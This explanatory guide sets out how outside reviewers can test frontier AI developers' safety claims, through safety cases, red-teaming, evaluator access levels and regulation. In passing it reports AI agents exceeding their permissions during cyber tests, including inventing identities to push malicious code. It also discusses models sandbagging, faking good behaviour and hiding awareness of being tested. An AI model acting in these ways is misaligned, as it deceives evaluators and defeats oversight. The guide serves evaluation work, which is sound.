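# How pre-release reviewers should test frontier AI models' claimed safety limits

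## What pre-release review is and who does it

Pre-release review is the outside examination of an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. The developer usually makes a claim about the model's dangers. It may say that the model lacks a harmful ability, such as being able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Or it may acknowledge that the model has the ability but say that its safeguards against misuse stop people from getting that help. A reviewer is anyone outside the developer who checks such a claim, either by testing the model or by examining the developer's evidence.

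### Frontier models and safety frameworks

Reviewers concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Legislators need a more precise definition and have based theirs on computing power. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). California and New York use the same figure, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Computing power is only an indirect measure of ability. The British government's AI Security Institute has also used it to choose which systems to examine, and concedes in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that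 it could miss others that pose a risk.

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance which dangers they will test for and what they will do about the results. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. These frameworks centre on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, describes the usual procedure. The developer first tests whether the model crosses a threshold, for example by giving substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If it does, the developer applies safeguards, tests how well they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.

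If a developer says its model is below a capability threshold, the reviewer tests the model's abilities. If the developer acknowledges that the model is above the threshold, the safety claim depends on the safeguards, so the reviewer tests those. Mistakes in the ability tests are harder to recover from, because a model wrongly judged to be below the threshold may never have its safeguards tested.

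Safeguards work at several points between the user and a harmful answer. Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines certain requests. Filters sit outside the model and block dangerous inputs or outputs. The developer can also monitor use for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. Identity checks and phased access limit who can reach the model. Most of these safeguards appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a guide to the commitments that the European Union invites developers of general-purpose AI to sign. All but refusal training depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once a developer lets people download the model's weights (the numbers set during training), users can run it without the filters and can try to train the refusals away.

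Cybersecurity shows why developers cannot simply disable every dangerous capability. An engineer has to find a software flaw before repairing it, and often writes a small program that exploits the flaw to prove it is real. An attacker does the same work without making the repair. The European Code (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation as ways a model could enable large-scale attacks. Defenders want both capabilities, so a model that refused all such requests would leave them worse off, but answering every request would give anyone the means to attack. The developer therefore has to set a misuse limit within cybersecurity, between requests the model should serve and those it should refuse, even though two people may send the same request for opposite reasons.

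### The reviewers

In the United States, the main government reviewer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It tests models for capabilities that bear on national security. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, and specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations.

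The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has been building its testing team since November 2023. Its remit, according to its account of its first year, covers chemical and biological misuse, cyber offence, the effects of AI on individuals and society, the ability of models to act on their own for long stretches, and the strength of safeguards. State bodies have an advantage in some of this work because working out in detail how an attack might unfold can depend on secret information about who would attempt it. The institute considers the science too young for an outside evaluation to certify that a system is safe, and describes its tests as a snapshot of what a system can do and where it is vulnerable.

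Private and non-profit reviewers tend to specialise:

- METR, a research non-profit, measures how well models work autonomously. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's time) that a model can finish with a given reliability.
- SecureBio, also a non-profit, works on biological risk. Its Virology Capabilities Test asks about the practical problems that virologists meet in the laboratory.
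- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues aims of its own while appearing to cooperate.
- Irregular, a security firm, tests offensive cyber skills.

OpenAI has drawn on all four. For GPT-5, released in 2025, it arranged outside assessments of long autonomous tasks, scheming and deception, planning of laboratory work, and offensive cybersecurity, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

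The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that few organisations could do pre-release reviews rigorously and securely, and that their results were hard to compare without technical standards. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, while questions persisted about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

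### Three forms of review

In November 2025 OpenAI sorted its work with outside assessors into three forms. The distinctions hold for other developers too, and they matter because the phrase "external experts" in a release document can cover very different amounts of checking.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to test a model's capability and reaches its own finding. This suits cases where the team already has a good test, or where the developer's method might be the source of the error. OpenAI has supplied early versions of models for independent evaluation before release, and the teams testing biology and cybersecurity tried them both with and without safeguards. Re-running the developer's tests is a weaker check because it can expose a bug or a scoring mistake but repeats any flaw in the tests' design.

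In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiments, and outside reviewers read the plan, data and reasoning and point out where these fall short. OpenAI chose this kind of review for gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models from 2025. Because anyone could download and retrain the models, OpenAI needed to know whether a malicious actor could fine-tune them to reach the level that its Preparedness Framework labels "High" in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Testing the models as released would not have shown this, so OpenAI's staff fine-tuned gpt-oss adversarially, to bring out its most harmful capabilities, and measured the result.

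Few organisations other than the large developers have the computing infrastructure and expertise to repeat OpenAI's fine-tuning experiment. OpenAI instead spent several weeks sharing the details of its fine-tuning approach and the records of its test runs with outside assessors, who returned structured recommendations. Some of these changed the final fine-tuning process. The company recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest.

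Methodology review is a useful check, but as the Frontier Model Forum points out, it cannot catch implementation errors that show up only when somebody runs the test. The outside assessors of OpenAI's gpt-oss saw records of the runs, which helped, but they had no second measurement to compare with the company's. If OpenAI had trained its simulated attacker badly, they would have had to notice it from those records. The case for relying on review also rests partly on outside teams' limited resources, though a developer could in principle lend them computing power. Review still seems a reasonable choice for gpt-oss, because an under-resourced outside team might have failed at fine-tuning and made the model look safer than it was.

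The third form is probing by subject-matter experts, who work with the model on problems they devise and record their judgements in a structured survey. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It gave a panel of experts a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, and asked them to try biological scenarios from start to finish. The experts then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They also marked where it gave real step-by-step help and where it only summarised.

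Probing suits questions that a fixed set of test items handles badly, such as whether a model's advice would work in a real laboratory. It is less reliable for judging how much a novice would gain, because experts can only make an informed guess and easily forget what beginners find hard. A more direct method is to compare how people do on tasks with and without the model. The AI Security Institute runs such studies but finds them too slow to cover every area of concern. OpenAI used its panel as one input among several, which is about as much as reviewers should rely on one.

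Developers can combine these forms of review, and a model's distance from a capability threshold is a sensible guide to how much review it needs. For a model far below every threshold, the Frontier Model Forum thinks a targeted check of the developer's own work may be enough. For a model near or past a threshold, the forum suggests adding tests by outsiders who use their own methods. Some developers go further and let reviewers work inside the company, which is called embedded assessment.

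### What is binding and what is voluntary

As of December 2026, most pre-release testing is still voluntary. The European Union comes closest to requiring it. Its AI Act binds developers who place general-purpose models on the European market, and they can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Developers who don't adopt the Code must show compliance in other ways, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's AI Office could enforce the rules on new models from August 2026 and on older ones a year later, under the schedule announced in 2025 and given in AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

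Developers that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter commit, under Appendix 3.5, to having qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The text at artificialintelligenceact.eu contains two exemptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already accepted, which means it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin, and brings no materially different way of causing harm. This exempts minor versions, but a developer could hardly use it for a model that sets a new record. The second covers a developer that searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer may then proceed, but must count the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption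 could matter a good deal because so few evaluators are available.

The Illinois act, SB 315, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California and New York don't require audits, but developers there must describe how they use third parties to assess risk.

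An Illinois audit differs from a pre-release test. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a framework and followed it, which doesn't require testing a model. The audit is yearly and doesn't have to come before any particular release. The law may still strengthen testing indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which must cover their use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. A company that firmly promises outside testing in its framework will be legally bound to keep that promise, which gives a cautious company a reason to word it vaguely.

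Federal pre-release review is voluntary. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for government testing before and after release, including in classified settings. A June executive order calls for participating developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. A classified benchmark of cyber skills determines which models the order covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

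In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made further promises, at first without dates. In December the companies agreed to some dates, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and hiring one does not commit a company to any particular test before its next release.

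Britain's system is also voluntary, but the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that he also said AISI already receives recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Later that month AISI ran 122 cyber tests on AI agents, models that act through software tools, and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried, unsuccessfully, to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code in a real open-source project. AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary use. They are still relevant to how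 Parliament might write a law, because a requirement to test "the model" could leave out the tools, credentials and network access that made those actions possible.

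## Turning a developer's safety claim into a testable statement

A reviewer cannot test a claim such as "the model poses no serious cyber risk" until somebody decides what result would disprove it. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI guide for policymakers, suggests three questions for any claim about an AI system: what exactly the developer is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. The guide is mainly about exaggerated claims of ability, such as when a company infers from a model's results on a science exam that it can reason broadly. Developers can also make the opposite mistake and infer that a model is harmless because it did badly on a few narrow tasks.

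### Inability claims and safeguard claims

The two kinds of safety claim need different evidence. An inability claim is that the model lacks a dangerous ability, so it has to hold even with every safeguard switched off. A safeguard claim relies on the safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) call this a "control" argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They also describe "trustworthiness" arguments, which hold that a capable model will reliably choose to behave well, but these matter more for models acting on their own than for misuse by people.

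To check an inability claim, testers remove the safeguards and try hard to make the model succeed. If the model repeatedly fails, that supports the claim. To check a safeguard claim, testers leave the safeguards on and try to get past them. Refusals are evidence for a safeguard claim but not for inability, since a model that declines to write an exploit may still be able to write one.

Inability claims are the simpler of the two, but they depend on assumptions that developers may leave unstated. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list three that apply to existing models:

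- The developer has thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm.
- The test tasks are good stand-ins for the real thing, so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real attack by some other route.
- The testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify these assumptions when the risk is people misusing a model, but they see no clear way to justify them when the risk is a model acting autonomously. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and to halt development where the defence is inadequate. A reviewer who disagrees about halting development can still ask the developer for a list of its assumptions.

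An inability claim also weakens as models improve. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* explains that near a capability threshold, it matters much more whether the tests reflect real danger, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model is deliberately underperforming. A reviewer should therefore ask how far below the threshold the model scored, and treat a score just below it as a reason to test the safeguards as well. Some developers have already moved to safeguard claims. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic, which had recently switched on its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards for a new model.

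Even then, the developer has to make some inability claims. The AI Security Institute points out that a developer relying on filters to stop malicious users must also argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally. Filters aimed at users do little to prevent harm that the model itself intends.

### From a policy sentence to a requirement

A typical usage policy says that users are not allowed to carry out malicious cyber attacks with the model. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* turns this rule into a requirement on the developer that the safeguards must prevent users from doing so. Under this requirement, an attack carried out with the model's help shows that the safeguards failed, not just that a user broke the rules.

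The institute recommends that developers also name the threat actors and any assumptions. Published safety research has details that can fill these in. Goemans and colleagues describe each risk by its actor, its method of harm and its target. In their example, a technical non-expert finds and exploits vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. A requirement built from these parts might read:

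> With refusal training, input and output filters, and account bans in place, a person with no security training and less than $30,000, using the public service for up to three months, cannot get enough help from the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice security professional could. This assumes that nobody has stolen the model's weights and that the developer fixes known weaknesses in the filters every day.

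Three months is arbitrary, but a developer has to choose some period. The actor named in the requirement determines how much skill, time and money the red team (people paid to try to defeat the safeguards) should have. The harm determines which requests they try to get the model to answer. The list of safeguards fixes the configuration, so the developer can't test one set of filters and release another. The assumptions mark what the test leaves out. A well-funded state team falls outside this requirement, so the developer should either write another requirement for such a team or explain why it isn't needed.

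"Cannot" and "enough help" are still too vague. No safeguard stops every attempt, so the developer should state how much effort the safeguards must withstand, such as the number of hours a skilled red-teamer should need to get a useful answer. Otherwise, the developer and the reviewer could disagree about whether a successful attack means the safeguards failed.

### The five steps of a safeguard evaluation

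The institute sets out five steps for developers: state the requirements, list the safeguards, document the evidence that they work, plan to reassess them, and judge whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. A reviewer can ask for the documents from each step.

The developer should give the reviewer the requirements in writing before the reviewer receives the test results. Otherwise, the developer can adjust the requirements to fit the results. A usage policy alone, or a threshold with no named actor, is not specific enough to test.

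For the second step, the reviewer should receive a description of every safeguard planned for the released system. The institute divides these into system, access and maintenance safeguards. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has all three kinds.

| Type | Purpose | Examples from Clymer and colleagues | What a gap might look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| System safeguards | Stop people who have access from getting harmful help | Refusal training; filters on inputs and outputs | The filters cover the chat product but not the interface for programmers |
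| Access safeguards | Keep threat actors out of the system entirely | Identity checks; account bans | A banned user can easily open another account |
| Maintenance safeguards | Keep the other safeguards effective over time | Rewards for reporting jailbreaks (ways past the safeguards); daily updates to block them | Nobody is responsible for acting on reports |

The institute's document doesn't cover security against model theft, so a reviewer has to ask about that separately. The institute also accepts that developers may keep commercially sensitive details from some of the parties involved. Withholding them from the public is reasonable, but a reviewer needs to know what a safeguard does to tell whether the tests covered it.

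Evidence for the third step can come from red-team exercises, tests on existing sets of harmful requests, or automated attacks that use AI. The institute wants third parties either to gather some of this evidence or to assess what the developer gathered. The reviewer should receive each result with the safeguard configuration that was tested. Results from only a fixed set of requests are incomplete evidence, because an attacker who is refused will reword the request and try again. The evidence is also incomplete if the developer tested each safeguard separately and can't explain how the results combine.

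Safeguards that work on release day may fail later, as more people look for weaknesses and share what they find. The reassessment plan should therefore specify when further tests will happen, who will run them and what result would make the developer act, which a promise to "monitor and improve" does not. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that tests continuously and promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month. They call the month arbitrary, and say it would be too slow if a universal jailbreak (one method that works across many harmful requests) could let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

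In the last step, the developer explains in writing why the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. The institute encourages developers to have third parties critique this justification and to publish a version of it, redacted if necessary. If a developer instead hands over a folder of test results and leaves the reviewer to work out the argument, the reviewer should send it back, since the developer ought to commit to an argument that others can challenge.

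### How a safety case breaks a claim down

Such a justification usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. Engineers already write safety cases in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and rail. Earlier writers had identified inability arguments as one kind of AI safety case, and Goemans and colleagues then wrote a detailed template for an inability argument about cyber attacks.

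Their top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that directly, so they break it down in stages:

1. They divide cyber risk into conventional attacks and novel ones.
2. For conventional attacks, the developer picks the easiest ways in which the model could help someone do harm. A model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
3. The developer chooses test tasks that stand in for each of these, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a practice system.
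4. The developer runs the tasks and compares the model's results with a human baseline.

The bottom claim is one that a reviewer can check, for instance that the model scored no higher than an apprentice security professional on a set of vulnerability-discovery tasks. Every stage above it rests on a side-claim. For example, the developer has to argue that its list of attacks is complete enough and that the exercises resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues also include "defeaters", which are reasons why the evidence might fail to support a claim. The side-claims and defeaters deserve most of a reviewer's time, because a test score can be accurate even when the conclusion drawn from it is wrong.

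A developer can't write tests for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies instead on evidence that the developer will watch for new attacks, revise the safety case when they appear and respond effectively. Even an inability case therefore depends partly on promises about the developer's future conduct.

### The branches of a misuse safety case

Clymer and colleagues wrote a comparable case for safeguards. Its top claim, C0, is that an AI assistant does not increase a certain class of risk above a threshold, T. Three claims support it. C1 is that the assistant could only raise the risk above T by helping novices along one pathway. C2 is that the risk from this help stays below T as long as the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its procedures. C3 is that the safeguards will remain in place and keep working.

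C0 needs all three, but testing can check only some of what lies beneath them.

| Branch | Support for it | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| C1: helping novices along one pathway is the only serious risk | Experts' assessment of capability tests | The test results; whether the experts have missed another route is a judgement |
| C2.1: the developer will correct problems within a month | Its written procedures | Very little before release, though a practice drill would help |
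| C2.2.1: the main red-team evaluation does not overstate the safeguards | Red-team results, records of hiring and pay, expert opinion | Most of it, except whether the chosen requests are representative |
| C2.2.2: the estimate of how much account bans slow attackers is cautious | A separate red team's attempts to get round identity checks | The legal methods; experts must estimate the effect of illegal ones |
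| C2.2.3 and C2.2.4: the risk calculation is cautious, even if the safeguards suddenly fail | Expert estimates | The arithmetic, but few of the inputs |
| C2.3: forecast risk is below T | The result of the calculation | Whether the result follows from the inputs |
| C3: the safeguards will stay in place | Promises, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them | Very little before release |

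Red-team testing provides the most solid evidence. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each request takes. Those times go into a calculation of uplift, which is how much having the model increases people's chance of causing harm. Clymer and colleagues want the red-teamers to be more competent on average than the novices they represent, to earn large sums for success and to have no shares in the company. A reviewer can check all this from contracts and payments.

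Some claims that look easy to check depend on expert judgement. In the example, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours after release, but after every three successful requests during the red-team evaluation. More frequent updates make the red team's work harder, so the test could overstate the protection. Clymer and colleagues nevertheless call the arrangement conservative, because experts judge that a novice gains nothing further from more than three answers a day. If the experts are wrong and an attacker benefits from ten answers a day, the released system will be easier to exploit than the one the red team faced. The experts' estimate is harder to verify than the update schedule.

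The case also assumes that the model will behave after release as it does in tests. This assumption rests partly on a 2025 judgement that models at the time could not fake good behaviour well enough to pass safety testing. A developer should have to make that judgement afresh for each new model. The assumption also rests on a reason specific to biology. Clymer and colleagues think that nobody capable of secretly corrupting a model's training data would want to help novices develop pathogens. A developer using the same structure for a cyber claim could not rely on that reason, since a criminal group might well want a model that helps with hacking.

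This kind of case probably works less well for cybersecurity in general. Clymer and colleagues say the case is hard to make where a few requests could lead to significant harm, or where there are too many routes to harm for any set of requests to represent them all. For the second problem, they suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to harmless uses. If attackers can't get the model to help even with those, they probably can't get help with the rest. This seems sensible, but the developer would still have to show that the chosen tasks are the easiest to get past the safeguards.

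Safety-case writers disagree about whether to put a number on acceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues used a qualitative threshold because they thought a number would suggest more rigour than anyone could yet deliver. Clymer and colleagues use a numerical one. They concede that their calculation is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. A number helps reviewers because they can change an input and see whether the conclusion still holds. If a small change in one expert's estimate would push the risk above the threshold, the developer hasn't established that the risk is below it. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one possible approach, which developers are expected to adapt and keep revising after release.

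### What developers' frameworks commit them to

Developers' own safety frameworks are much less specific than either safety case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation SaferAI, scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored just over 50%.

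Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared the top score of 40% on deployment measures, the study's term for safeguards against misuse. Only OpenAI and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, described any process for outside verification that these measures are sufficient. Both kept the choice of whether to use it, and each scored 25% on that criterion. No developer set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Anthropic's standard at the time was that realistic attackers should be "highly unlikely" to "consistently" get information that "greatly" increased their ability to cause catastrophe. A reviewer would have to define each of those words numerically before testing the claim.

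The scores measure written commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse than those commitments. A careful company may write little down, while xAI promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the accompanying report. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. For these reasons, the ranking deserves less weight than the gaps that nearly all the developers share. Those gaps are a problem for reviewers because a vague framework gives them no fixed standard for judging a release.

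Two developers weakened their commitments while the study was under way. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards, but by August it had dropped that commitment. Google DeepMind had said it would update its safety cases through red-teaming, but later said only that it might do so if it thought this necessary.

Anthropic has changed its framework the most since then. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2, from May 2025. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, provides for regular Risk Reports and for outside reviewers to comment publicly on some of them. Those reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish freely, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. This is an improvement, since all 12 developers had scored zero on promising not to interfere with outsiders'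 findings.

The new policy does much less to ensure that outsiders verify safeguards. It requires external review only when a report covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has redacted the report too heavily for readers to judge its conclusions. According to Anthropic's change log, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, has also been able to request a review since April 2026. In either case, the reviewers assess the report's reasoning and need not test the safeguards. Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months, not with each release. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

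Anthropic's policy contains one commitment that outsiders could test. For chemical and biological weapons, the company promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier set of filters, so a red team could attack both and compare the results. The broader standard calls for a strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This standard is now a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic expects to meet but doesn't guarantee. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a safety claim rests on the company's own commitments or on its recommendations to the industry.

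Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also revised their documents. Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it is better than the previous version but still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules and covers the use of outside experts. OpenAI still bases its decisions about the most serious risks on its Preparedness Framework. By August, it was preparing a new version of that framework too, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Because these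 frameworks change so often, a developer should state which version each safety claim relies on, and the reviewer should hold the developer to that version throughout the review.

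## The access and records a reviewer needs, and how to secure them

A reviewer can't test even a precisely worded safety claim if the developer supplies the wrong version of the model, too few records or too little time. The European Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't explain what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the question into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time to work.

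Access to a model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box, depending on how much of its internals an evaluator can see. With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests and reads the replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access opens up all of the internals and lets the evaluator retrain the model. Black-box tests can differ greatly, because the evaluator might be using the model with all its safeguards on or a helpful-only version with the filters switched off, so anyone who reads that outsiders had black-box access still needs to ask which version they used.

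### Matching access to the claim

The claim determines which kinds of access a reviewer should insist on.

| Access | What it helps to check | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Release configuration: the model with the safeguards it will have on release | Whether the safeguards withstand people trying to get past them | Whether results from another set-up apply to the product people will use |
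| Helpful-only version | Whether the model lacks a dangerous ability | Whether the model failed a task or merely refused it |
| Reasoning traces: the working text a model writes before it answers | Why the model failed or refused | Whether a low score reflects lack of skill or deliberate underperformance |
| Model internals | Whether the model recognises a test without writing that down; what retraining can bring out | Anything the model does not put into words |
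| Earlier checkpoints: copies saved during training | Whether worrying behaviour appeared and then vanished | Whether training removed the behaviour or hid it |
| Safeguard logs | Whether monitors flag misuse and staff respond in time | What happens after a filter raises an alarm |
| Staff and documents | How the developer got its results and whether people follow its procedures | What the developer's own tests left out |

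A reviewer needs at least the helpful-only version to test a claim that the model lacks an ability, and the release configuration to test a claim about its safeguards. The public product is a poor substitute for the helpful-only version, partly because request limits may leave evaluators with too few results. A reviewer with both versions can run the same tasks on each to see how much of the model's ability the safeguards block.

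Charnock and colleagues combine access and information into three levels. AL1, black-box access with minimal information, might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. AL2, grey-box access with substantial information, suits a significant jump in capability. AL3, white-box access with comprehensive information, suits a still larger jump, or a case where the release decision depends on the result. They believe the levels match three standards named in the European Code, but that is their own reading of it. The size of the jump shouldn't be the only guide, because even a minor update could push a model that is just below a capability threshold past it, and may therefore need more than AL1.

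Safeguard logs matter because a filter achieves little if nobody looks at what it flags. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a GovAI paper, suggests checking how much activity the monitors cover, how many flags are discarded by later filters, and how quickly somebody reviews the rest. The paper proposes these checks for the developer's own AI agents, but a reviewer can also apply them to customer activity. An unreleased model has no customer logs yet, so the reviewer must rely on logs from its predecessor or from a red-team exercise. The advantage of the exercise is that the red team knows exactly what it tried, so the reviewer can look for each attempt in the developer's log.

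Documents can show that a developer tested its safeguards against weak attacks or left out part of the system. Staff can say whether colleagues follow the written procedure, and may know of gaps that nobody has written down. But staff may be less open with an outsider, and a developer can choose which documents to hand over, so a reviewer should compare staff accounts, the documents and the test results.

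### The case for deeper access

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and the auditing institute AVERI, bases its case for such access on evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than after release. Evaluators mostly look for this awareness in the reasoning traces, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model, the internal signals a model produces as it works, and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. An outside evaluator with only the reasoning traces would have missed most of the awareness Anthropic found.

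Apollo therefore asks for five things as a minimum: raw reasoning traces, the ability to fine-tune the model, versions with reduced safeguards, all relevant tools, and activations. If a developer can suppress the internal signals linked to recognising a test, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. More generally, it asks for parity: outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Parity is probably the most useful of these proposals for a reviewer, who can compare the access on offer with the methods in the developer's report without having to decide in the abstract how much access is enough.

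Apollo is mainly concerned with scheming. Its argument applies to misuse mostly where the developer claims the model lacks the ability to help, because a model that noticed the test might hide its skill. Access to activations is much less useful for testing whether filters can stop a novice. Apollo also runs evaluations for developers, so it has an interest in wider access, although the figures it relies on here are Anthropic's.

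Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outsiders to examine the whole company as well as its models. They think that testing a model in isolation can mislead, since harm may also come from poor information security or from a model that the company uses only internally. They argue that publishing more information can't establish trust by itself, because developers have legitimate reasons to keep many details secret and interpreting the details takes expertise. In other industries, companies have a poor record of checking their own work. They propose that independent auditors see the confidential material, including governance records and how the company allocates its computing power, and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

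They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. They recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. They want the most advanced developers to reach it in the near term.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

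An access level describes what evaluators received, while an assurance level describes how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Nobody can yet perform an AAL-4 audit, so every current review takes some of the developer's statements on trust. The reviewer should list these statements, which may include even the claim that the model under test is the one the developer will release.

### When to test, and when to test again

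Reviewers often get very little time. Charnock and colleagues, in their study of access levels, report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the other extreme, they consider windows of more than 20 business days. In a few days, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they may not manage to write new ones for an unfamiliar ability or find the cause of an odd result. Rushed tests can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and in the second case a longer review may also help the developer.

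In 2024 AISI was considering running most of its tests on "proxy" models, which resemble the model due for release and are available earlier, according to *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. AISI saw how to define "similar enough" as an open question. A reviewer who tests a proxy should at least repeat a sample of the tests on the final version. If the final version scores noticeably higher, the proxy's results can't support a claim that the model lacks a capability.

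A finding can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They would attach to each finding the assumptions it depends on, and withdraw the finding automatically when one of those assumptions fails. The AI Security Institute includes model updates, new tools, fine-tuning and outside advances in elicitation among the reasons to test again. The kind of change is a guide to which tests to repeat:

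- After further training, the reviewer should repeat both the capability tests and the safeguard tests, since training can add abilities and weaken refusals.
- After the developer adds tools or allows more computing power per task, the capability tests need repeating, because the same model can now do more.
- After a change to filters, monitoring or account rules, the safeguard tests need repeating.
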